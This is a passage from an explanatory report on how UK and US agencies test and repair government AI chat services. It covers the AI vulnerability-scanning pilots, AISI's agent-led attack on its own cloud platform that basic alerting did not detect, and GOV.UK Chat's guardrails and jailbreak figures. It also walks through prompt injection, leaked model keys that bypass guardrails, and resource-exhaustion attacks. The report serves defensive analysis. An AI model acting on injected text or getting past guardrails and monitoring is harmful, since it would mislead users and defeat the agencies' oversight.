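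The flaw resembles prompt injection because a stranger's text reached an automated system that acted on it. The developers presumably thought of the comment as information for the system, just as an official thinks of a consultation response as material to summarise. In both cases, the system also has privileges that the stranger lacks.

A runner executes a valid command every time, whereas a model follows an injected instruction only some of the time. But the runner is easier to repair because, unlike the model, it has a reliable way to keep data separate from commands. Developers can pass the comment as a value that the runner never interprets as code, much as a parameterised query passes values to a database. They can also let only trusted contributors start the automation, and give its token fewer permissions.

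Suppose the developers replaced the vulnerable step with an AI assistant that reads each comment and decides what to deploy. Passing the comment as a value would no longer be enough, because the assistant would receive it in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions. The limits on who can start the automation and what its access token can do would still work.

### Reading the code or probing the system

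AISI tried both approaches on its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the platform with no real data or users. The staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

Reading the source code took the least effort to set up. The staff gave a commercial coding agent a private repository and asked it to act as a security reviewer. This produced more reports rated "high" or "critical" than the other approaches, but many of the problems turned out to be less serious or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and other code already protected against some of the rest. Only experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this approach took the most human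 time.

The other two approaches attacked the staging system directly. In one, an autonomous agent built with Inspect, AISI's testing framework, tried to read information that an ordinary researcher should not see. In the other, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

Both models found the same unexpected flaw in how the platform isolated users from each other. An ordinary user could combine five steps to access other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model used less than £150 of tokens to find this attack, and the whole exercise used less than £1,000. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. AISI has since fixed it, including on the production platform, which was also affected.

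The platform's developers define its cloud infrastructure in code, so the mistake was probably visible there in some form, but AISI credits only the two live approaches with finding it. A live attack also settles disputes about a flaw's severity, because the agent either reads the forbidden file or doesn't. Microsoft is applying the same idea in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, reported that selected agencies could preview MDASH, in which teams of AI agents find software flaws and then test whether an attacker could exploit them.

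AISI's exercise also tested its monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials.

### Project Dromos and the total of 1,352

The government then ran a second pilot. On 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the two pilots together had used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 repositories in 18 departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Narayan also announced an urgent extension of the work. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, gave the initiative's name as Project Dromos and put the extra funding at £24 million.

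The total almost certainly includes the 407 findings from the first pilot. Narayan attributed the total to both pilots, and the Cabinet Office's press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), links to the first pilot's case study when it mentions the pilots. If officials counted findings the same way in both pilots, the second added 945.

Much less is known about those 945. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre had planned for the second pilot to include more departments, more models and unpublished government code. The government appears not to have released a similar account of this pilot, so its cost, methods and share of findings in unpublished code are unclear.

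At the first pilot's rate of £32 a finding, the tokens for all 1,352 would have cost about £43,000, less than 0.2% of the £24 million. Even if private code costs several times as much to scan, tokens should still be a small part of the budget. Checking and repairing flaws takes far more labour than scanning, and the centre stressed that every finding still had to go through the normal process for fixing software.

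Outsiders also cannot tell how dangerous the findings were. Chapman noted that the government had not broken them down by severity or department, and mentioned press reports of a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed digital service. This may be the GitHub flaw the centre described in June. If so, the code would first have run on the machine that automates the service's development, and the attacker would have needed further steps to reach the service itself.

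The published accounts also give no breakdown by type of system or flaw. Neither the centre's case study nor Narayan's statement mentions chat services, prompt injection or denial of service. They are therefore no evidence that either pilot examined a chat service, or that anyone found such a flaw in one, repaired it before production and retested it. Some of the 548 repositories may well belong to chat services, but the total does not show whether any do.

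### How much departments have repaired

Officials have given different accounts of how many vulnerabilities were repaired. In June the Government Cyber Coordination Centre said that all critical weaknesses had been fixed, and that departments had patched critical and high-risk issues "assessed as exploitable". Narayan applied the phrase "find and address" to all 1,352 vulnerabilities. The Cabinet Office wrote that the pilots had helped to "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities". In December, according to Chapman, the government again claimed a complete repair only for the critical ones.

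These statements can be consistent if "address" can mean changing the code, relying on a compensating control or deciding that the risk is small enough to accept. The Cabinet Office's word "fix" is harder to support, because the case study it links to describes some findings that already had compensating controls and does not claim that departments fixed everything below the critical level.

The share of findings covered by the claim of complete repair depends on how many were critical. It is less than 1% if there were ten and more than a third if there were 500. Findings with lower ratings can also be dangerous in combination. The attack on AISI's platform needed five steps, and EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past several separate protections.

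Officials have not published repair times for the pilots, although they list slow repair as a main cause of risk in their own guidance. A critical flaw left open for six weeks after discovery is much more dangerous than one that developers fix the same afternoon, but both eventually count as remediated. The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning* reports the government's claim that a separate programme, the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, has greatly reduced the time needed to fix some of the most serious weaknesses. That result does not apply to the AI pilots, because the service continuously checks public bodies' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, while the pilots looked for previously unidentified flaws in source code.

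It is also unclear who confirmed the repairs. The developers who wrote a fix may have checked it themselves, or a separate team may have repeated the original attack and tried variations. This matters for flaws like the GitHub one, where a quick repair might block comments structured like the original attack but still let other comments trigger commands. An independent tester could usefully report how many repairs were tested and how many failed the first time, without publishing the attack.

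The government also said it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws. This is reassuring only if the affected systems kept logs that would have recorded an attack and someone searched them. AISI's basic alerting system would also have produced no evidence of the attacks AISI's own agent made on the platform.

In late November, an attack affected the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Carer's Allowance, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. Chapman reported that the attackers may have used AI tools and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had ordered a review of the government's cyber defences. The attack does not show that the pilots' repairs failed, because the attackers could have used a stolen password or a flaw in code that the pilots never scanned.

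### More than 100 serious flaws found from outside

Outsiders were still finding flaws a month after Narayan's statement. On 11 November, Lojo (2026) reported in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* that a researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws, including exposed secrets and gaps in access control. Two days later, Kobie (2026) reported in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that the security company ControlPlane had found leaked credentials and other vulnerabilities in government code. The two articles probably describe the same research, so their findings should not be added together.

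This is consistent with the claim about critical findings, which covers only the flaws that the pilots identified. The researcher may have looked at other repositories or at code written since the scans. The pilots' models may also have missed some of these flaws, or departments may have known about them and given them a low priority. The last two explanations would be more worrying for Project Dromos. The government could test them by comparing the researcher's list with its own.

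Someone who reads public code from outside may also rate flaws differently, because they can't see every compensating control and could break the law by trying a leaked password on a live system. AISI's engineers rejected many "high" or "critical" ratings for reasons an outsider might not have known. But a valid password in a public file needs little interpretation.

Leaked credentials are a particular danger for a chat service that rents its model. A stranger with the supplier's key could send requests straight to the model at the agency's expense. These requests would bypass the agency's server, so its input cap, guardrails and per-user limits would not apply. Only controls set at the supplier, such as a spending cap, would limit the bill.

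The agency has to cancel the key and issue a new one, because deleting it from the current version of the code leaves it in the repository's earlier versions and in any copies other people have made. The agency should then check the supplier's usage records for requests that its own server did not make.

### Which chat service flaws are visible in the code

Code review works well for finding many of the ordinary web flaws that make an injection serious, but it is much less useful for predicting how the model will respond. The table shows what a reviewer can find in the code and what a tester has to learn from the running service.

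| Flaw | What a reviewer can find in the code | What needs the running service |
|---|---|---|
| Missing limits | A model call with no output cap, or endless retries | Whether the chosen limits keep waits short |
| Unchecked history | A server that verifies only the latest message | Whether the repair works in the deployed version |
| Unsafe output handling | A page that inserts the reply as HTML | Whether other screens, including suppliers' products, display it safely |
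| Excess permissions | A tool that lets the model choose the claimant's number | The permissions that administrators have really granted |
| Outdated software | A listed version of vLLM with a known flaw | Which version is in production |
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text reaching a model that has tools | How often an attack succeeds |
| Weak guardrail | Messages that skip the guardrail | How many attacks it misses and how many claimants it blocks |
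| Planted documents | An upload route that anyone can use | Whether the index already contains hostile text |

Code review can find missing limits. Suppose the server code limits each typed message to 2,000 tokens but sends the whole conversation to the model without a cap. A reviewer can see this by following a message from the browser to the model call. In the earlier example of a 100-turn conversation, reprocessing the history would cost about $5. Measuring how many such conversations the service can handle still requires a load test.

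Source code shows only part of a chatbot's permissions. When a team defines its cloud infrastructure in code, a reviewer can read which tables the chatbot's account may open. If an administrator later grants wider access by hand, the repository still shows the old, narrower setting. A reviewer also can't always tell whether a permission is excessive. The chatbot that gave Black Lantern Security's tester real customer records was working as its developers intended, so to recognize the flaw, a reviewer would have had to know that the table held sensitive data and that strangers could open the site.

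Prompt injection is not a mistake on any particular line of code, but a reviewer can establish that an uploaded letter reaches the model, that the model can call a payment tool, and that nothing checks the call before it runs. These findings are enough to justify a redesign, even without an attack success rate. But if the service only answers questions, the code looks much the same whether the model resists 99% of injections or 50%, because resistance depends on the model, which is not in the agency's repository.

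The same is true of decoy puzzles aimed at reasoning models. The code shows whether a limit on reasoning exists, but not whether the model can still answer the carer's question within that limit.

Teams can combine the two methods by turning each suspected flaw in the code into a short live test. If the reviewer reports a missing output cap, a tester sends one request for a very long reply to a staging copy and checks the token count. If the reviewer reports that the model can choose a claimant's number, the tester calls the tool with the number of a different, invented claimant. These tests should rule out most false alarms before they reach experienced engineers, whose time AISI found to be the main cost.

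## What agencies report about testing and fixing their chat services

Some governments require agencies to test AI systems before release, but agencies rarely have to publish which attacks worked or how their developers responded. Most public evidence about repairs therefore comes from accounts that agencies chose to give, the fullest of which is about GOV.UK Chat.

### What agencies must do before release

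Britain's main rules on AI security are voluntary. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Under the code, as summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), independent testers with relevant skills should test the security of every model, application and system before release, and developers should share the findings with whoever operates the system.

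The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, as copied in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, uses the word "shall" in many of its provisions. The code is voluntary, and "shall" marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to follow it. The code also calls for new security tests after a major update. It mentions limits on how fast people can query a model, but mainly as a way to stop them from copying or poisoning it.

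DSIT (2025) planned to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis of a global standard, and then to update the code to match. ETSI has since published the requirements, first as a technical specification and then as a European standard. The standard is also voluntary, but an agency can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

The UK government's AI playbook is also guidance, but it deals with public chatbots directly. It rates direct prompt injection against them as highly likely, with a low impact if only one user sees the reply and a high impact if someone acts on it. The playbook lists careful prompt wording, filters and a more resistant model as defences, but warns that none is sufficient. It advises departments not to put a chatbot on a public website unless they can accept the risk.

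The playbook also tells departments to test every update quantitatively and to be able to return to an earlier version. It refers them to OWASP's top 10 for risks to design against, including unbounded consumption.

British departments must publish transparency records about algorithmic tools used in decision-making. The record for GOV.UK Chat has a section on risks and mitigations, but DSIT gave no attack success rates there.

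In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it does not meet the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A chatbot that restates guidance may fall outside this definition, but one that processes benefit claims would probably fall within it. The testing requirement does not specifically mention prompt injection or resource exhaustion.

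Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to test for unintended bias before they put a system into production, but it covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions. A chat service could therefore fall outside the directive even if it gives the public wrong or manipulated answers.

### How GOV.UK Chat grew

According to the playbook, a chatbot with a limited number of users is far less risky than one open to everyone. GOV.UK Chat began with tight restrictions, which the Government Digital Service loosened in stages.

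| Stage | Users | Questions | Supplier of the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in late 2023 | Hundreds, by invitation | Not published | OpenAI |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | OpenAI |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Anthropic |
| Soft launch, 26 March to mid-May 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Anthropic |

The figures for the two pilots come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the web pilot, the team used a waiting list to control how many people joined, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). DSIT capped the app pilot at 2,000 users, who would lose access after four weeks.

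These caps were compensating controls that limited how many people could attack the service and how many could see a bad answer. The official launch on 14 May 2026 largely removed that protection. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, and anyone who signed in could opt in to the chat.

Users still have to sign in, and the text box has a character limit. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) mentions the character limit because screen readers announce it. The post, from August, still describes the service as experimental.

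### Flaws the team found and its response

The 2023 prototype retrieved whole web pages, and a question on an obscure subject could bring back so many long pages that they exceeded the model's token limit and the user got an error. The playbook's case study does not mention an attacker, but anyone who noticed which questions failed could have sent them repeatedly. The team now splits pages into short passages, which should remove the cause.

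In November 2024 DSIT acknowledged that internal testing of the chat service had produced jailbreaks. The early red teamers included security specialists from the Central Digital and Data Office, the prime minister's data science team and the Incubator for AI. Staff from across government later tried to make the service misbehave.

The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record that the engineers wrote that July, explains what they did about them. Red teaming had revealed several problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the prompt. It therefore decided to have a model check each answer before the user saw it, and considered three ways of doing this:

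- **Several checks:** A separate model call applies each rule. This makes it clear which rule an answer broke, but costs more, takes longer and uses up more of the supplier's quota.
- **One combined check:** A single call applies all the rules. This is cheaper and faster, but the long prompt is more likely to fail.
- **A specially trained model:** The team trains a model on examples of good and bad answers. This could be more accurate, but it needs a large set of examples and new training whenever the rules change.

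The team chose the combined check because it had performed well in tests and they could finish it in time for the pilot. The engineers acknowledged that they had not yet measured how often the guardrail blocked good answers, and they considered it acceptable for some bad answers to get through during a closed pilot.

This guardrail is a compensating control. The model can still write a harmful answer, and another model call has to catch it. The record describes tests of the guardrail's accuracy but contains no information on whether anyone repeated the original red-team attacks against it.

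According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, by April 2026 the service also had its input guardrail, and the output check returned the numbers of any rules an answer broke. Developers could therefore see why the service had blocked an answer.

The team has not published how many legitimate questions these checks block, but it reports that the service answers 88% of questions within its scope. If wrongly blocked questions count as unanswered, the checks block at most 12% of in-scope questions. The true share is probably far lower, because the service also declines questions when it cannot find enough guidance.

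The Government Digital Service said its general approach is to avoid fixes aimed at specific queries, because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. This policy should help prevent false repairs like the exact-phrase rule in the earlier example.

The guardrails also make later changes harder. Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds, and users liked a version that showed the first words while the model was still writing the rest. But the output guardrail checks a complete draft, so the team would have to redesign it before adopting that version. Checking each sentence separately might miss advice that is harmful only as a whole, and the team would need to repeat the attacks against the new design.

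### Who checked the work

Before the app pilot, AISI tested how well the service detected and prevented jailbreaking. The service's IT Health Check, a standard security test for government systems, also covered this and was completed in September 2025. DSIT reported in the transparency record that both tests "highlighted the overall resilience" of the service, and that both sets of testers warned that nobody could guarantee every jailbreaking attempt would fail.

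DSIT did not publish the number of attempts, the kinds of attack or any individual flaws. Readers cannot tell how long AISI spent on the test, or whether it found weaknesses that the team then fixed.

The code's recommendation of independent testers is also hard to apply here. AISI has its own specialists, but both it and the Government Digital Service are part of DSIT. AISI also advised on the guardrails it tested. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, said in a parliamentary answer in March 2026 that the team had worked with AISI and Anthropic to build guardrails and carry out red teaming.

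Testers who know a guardrail's design can attack it more effectively, and a model's developer knows its weaknesses. But people who helped to design a defence may miss the same attacks in testing that they missed in design. The IT Health Check is therefore a useful second opinion, although the transparency record does not name the testers.

### What 508 blocked attempts can prove

In the two pilots, the Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot and reported that its guardrails had stopped all of them. That is about one attempt for every 52 questions, if each attempt was a single question.

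If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula from the section on testing gives an upper limit of about 0.6% for the true success rate, with 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than this limit implies, for several reasons.

The agency did not explain how it identified an attempt. If it counted the questions that the guardrails had flagged, the perfect result would be partly circular, because an attack that got past the guardrails would not appear in the count. Reviewers could have found such an attack by reading conversations, but in the web pilot they scored only 1,084 of the 23,838 question-and-answer pairs. If ten attacks had succeeded unnoticed, a random sample of that size would have had a 37% chance of including at least one. The team also did other reviews, such as reading 2,135 questions from survey respondents, so the real chance was probably somewhat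 higher.

When the agency reported the 508 attempts, it described jailbreaking as tricking the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, which is narrower than DSIT's definition in the transparency record. Getting the chatbot to write a school essay is a successful jailbreak under DSIT's definition but perhaps not under the agency's.

The total also combines attempts on two systems, the web pilot, which used OpenAI's models, and the app pilot, which used Anthropic's. If attempts were spread evenly over the questions, only about 51 of the 508 were against the newer app pilot. With no successes in 51 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 6%. Lloyd confirmed that every attempt in the app pilot failed, but did not say how many there were.

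Finally, the people in the pilots may not have tried very hard to jailbreak the chat service. Most had come to ask about government services, and the agency has not published how persistent or skilled the others were. The internal red teamers did jailbreak it, but they were testing an earlier version with weaker guardrails.

None of this suggests that the service is easy to break, and most successful attacks on a service that only answers questions would do little harm. But a low success rate matters more after launch than in a pilot, because there are more attempts. If a tenth of the app's registered users each asked ten questions a year, and attempts were as common as in the pilots, there would be about 10,800 attempts a year. At a success rate of 0.6%, about 65 would work, and any one of them could give an attacker an embarrassing screenshot to publish.

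The Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), says the soft launch let the team check that its safety measures worked under real conditions, but it gives no new count of attempts.

### Capacity and cost

There is much less published evidence about denial of service. In June 2024, besides the error message and manual switch-off described earlier, the engineers planned to ask OpenAI to raise the chatbot's quota temporarily around the launch of the closed pilot. *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* explains that they were cautious because they wanted to avoid damaging the service's reputation.

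A higher quota helps a service handle a surge of real users, but it also lets an attacker use up the prepaid allowance faster unless each user has a limit.

By October that year, the service had automatic alerts for slow requests and heavily loaded servers as well as for the supplier's quota. *GOV.UK Chat Alerts* tells staff that when the load is high, they may need to add server capacity. Extra servers would help if the chat's own servers were the bottleneck, but if the supplier's quota had run out, they would only receive more errors.

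The Government Digital Service reported that the system coped comfortably with demand in the pilots, but demand was low. The app pilot averaged about 95 questions a day, and the soft launch about 300. Each answer took 10.7 seconds, so even during the soft launch there would usually have been no question in progress. The attacker in the earlier example, who asks one question a second, would send about 280 times as many. Real traffic comes in peaks, but smooth service at this level is still weak evidence that the system could handle a deliberate flood.

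The agency has not publicly described the mechanism the engineers had planned for the public launch, or reported a load test with resource-intensive questions. The service has since moved to Amazon's cloud, and the move may have solved the problem in another way. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the team can also see how much each person uses the chat, because users sign in. DSIT's terms of use from October 2025 do not mention a maximum number of questions, though the servers could still enforce one.

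### The Defense Department's medical chatbots

The US Defense Department asked users to look for flaws before it had chosen a product. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that specialises in such tests. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The department announced the results in January 2025.

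The participants produced more than 800 findings, which the department described as potential vulnerabilities and biases. The total mixes problems that developers would repair in different ways. A model is biased if it gives different advice to two patients with the same symptoms but different backgrounds, inaccurate if it gets a dosage wrong, and insecure if hidden text in a clinical note makes it leave out an allergy. All three problems could injure a patient, but the department did not publish how many findings were of each kind.

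Clinicians were well suited to finding the first two kinds. A doctor notices dangerous omissions that a security tester would miss, but may not know how to disguise an instruction or forge a chat history. So an exercise like this is better evidence about medical errors than about resistance to skilled attackers.

There was also no live service to repair. The department planned to use the results to develop benchmark datasets for judging future products, which could turn the findings into permanent tests. But the 800 findings don't show how many flaws a later product contained or how many its developers fixed.

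### How the reported repairs compare

The table lists what each account shows and what it leaves open. The accounts describe testing and repair more often than retesting.

| Case | What people examined | What they found | Response | Retest reported | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat: long pages, 2023 | The first prototype | Errors when pages exceeded the token limit | Later versions split pages into passages | None for this fault | The development team |
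| GOV.UK Chat: bad answers, 2024 | Replies to staff playing attackers | Problems that prompt wording could not fix | Output guardrail, a compensating control | Guardrail accuracy, but not the original attacks | The team and government colleagues |
| GOV.UK Chat: supplier's quota, 2024 | The design, without a reported attack | A surge could exhaust the quota and prepaid allowance | Error message, manual switch-off and alerts | None | The development team |
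| GOV.UK Chat: jailbreak defences, 2025 | The version for the app pilot | Overall resilience, with no individual flaws published | Not published | None | AISI and the IT Health Check testers |
| GOV.UK Chat: public pilots | Attempts by real users | 508 attempts, all reported as blocked | Continued monitoring | Not applicable | Government Digital Service |
| Defense Department medical chatbots | Three models in two possible uses | More than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases | Plans for benchmark datasets | None | Department staff and Humane Intelligence |

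Agencies may have done retests that are missing from the table. The Government Digital Service says it measures every change against predefined tests, and its team may have rerun the red-team attacks many times. But outsiders have no results from before and after a repair, so they cannot judge how much each change helped.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

New York's MyCity chatbot, a well-known failure of a government chat service, gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. Journalists got the wrong answers by asking ordinary questions, so this was not a security failure. A prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect, and a rate limit would only have reduced the number of wrong answers. The operator needed better source material, expert checks of the answers or a narrower range of subjects.

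GOV.UK Chat has worked on the same problem, and its accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as inaccurate unless it meets every standard for published government content, so many of the failures are incomplete rather than false. Still, if the service answered half of the 15,000 questions in the soft launch, about 750 answers would have failed to meet the standard at that rate. An ordinary user is therefore far more likely to see a mistake than the result of an attack.

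DSIT's terms make users responsible for checking the answers. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* argues that this approach has limits. The clearer and more personal an answer is, the more reasonable it is for users to assume that the service has already interpreted the rules for them. A carer who asks whether a part-time job will end her allowance wants the service to do this.

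Soon after America.gov launched, its operator stopped it from answering some political questions. This was not a security repair either, and no report suggested that an attacker had caused the original answers.

Attacks and ordinary model mistakes can be hard to tell apart in practice. An attacker can search for questions that a chatbot reliably gets wrong and send people links to them, without any injection. An operator who finds a false answer in the log may not be able to tell at first whether the model made a mistake or followed text in a planted document. The log needs to include the retrieved passages so someone can check.

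### What agencies leave out

Published accounts probably make government chat services look safer than they are on average. Agencies have reason to publish favourable results because they want people to trust a chatbot they are about to launch. If a chatbot fails its tests, the team may never announce that the project existed.

The information available about GOV.UK Chat depends heavily on the type of document. The Government Digital Service's public posts contain the 508 blocked attempts and the 90% accuracy score. Decision records that engineers wrote for their colleagues show that prompt wording could not fix some problems, that a deadline lay behind the choice of guardrail, and that the plan was to switch the service off by hand. The agency deserves credit for publishing those records, and it also told the public that internal testers had jailbroken the chatbot. Few agencies have been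 as open, so its service may look worse than those of agencies that have disclosed less.

Other accounts are too vague to compare. Intertek, a testing company, advertises a red-teaming project for a British government department that handles large amounts of sensitive data and was worried about prompt injection, jailbreaking, disclosure of personal data and excessive agency. Intertek does not name the department, so outsiders cannot connect the work to a particular service or find out whether that service later had an incident.

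In a 2024 parliamentary question, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the government had detected any prompt injection attacks in material from outside government. In a reply quoted on Willison's blog, Lord Vallance, a minister, said the government had assessed the risk in its framework for generative AI and kept it under review, but he did not say whether it had detected any attacks.

There is a case for keeping some details of a chatbot secret. When the Government Digital Service published the source code of GOV.UK Chat in January 2025, it kept the prompts in a private repository and removed them from the public code's history so that nobody could recover an older version. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons. The team's jailbreaking tests had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contain inflammatory language, as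 examples of what the chatbot should not produce, and the team worried about how that would look out of context.

This secrecy delays attackers, but it ends if one of them extracts the prompts. If the guardrails are much weaker against an attacker who knows their wording, the team should have someone who has read the prompts try to break them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules block people unfairly.

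The argument for secrecy is strongest for working attack text and unfixed flaws, and much weaker for totals. An agency could publish how many attempts its testers made, how many succeeded before and after each repair, who did the retest and how many legitimate questions the new guardrail blocked. An attacker would learn little from this information. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre went further in the first pilot of what became Project Dromos, when it explained step by step how a comment on GitHub could have run code, without naming the service.
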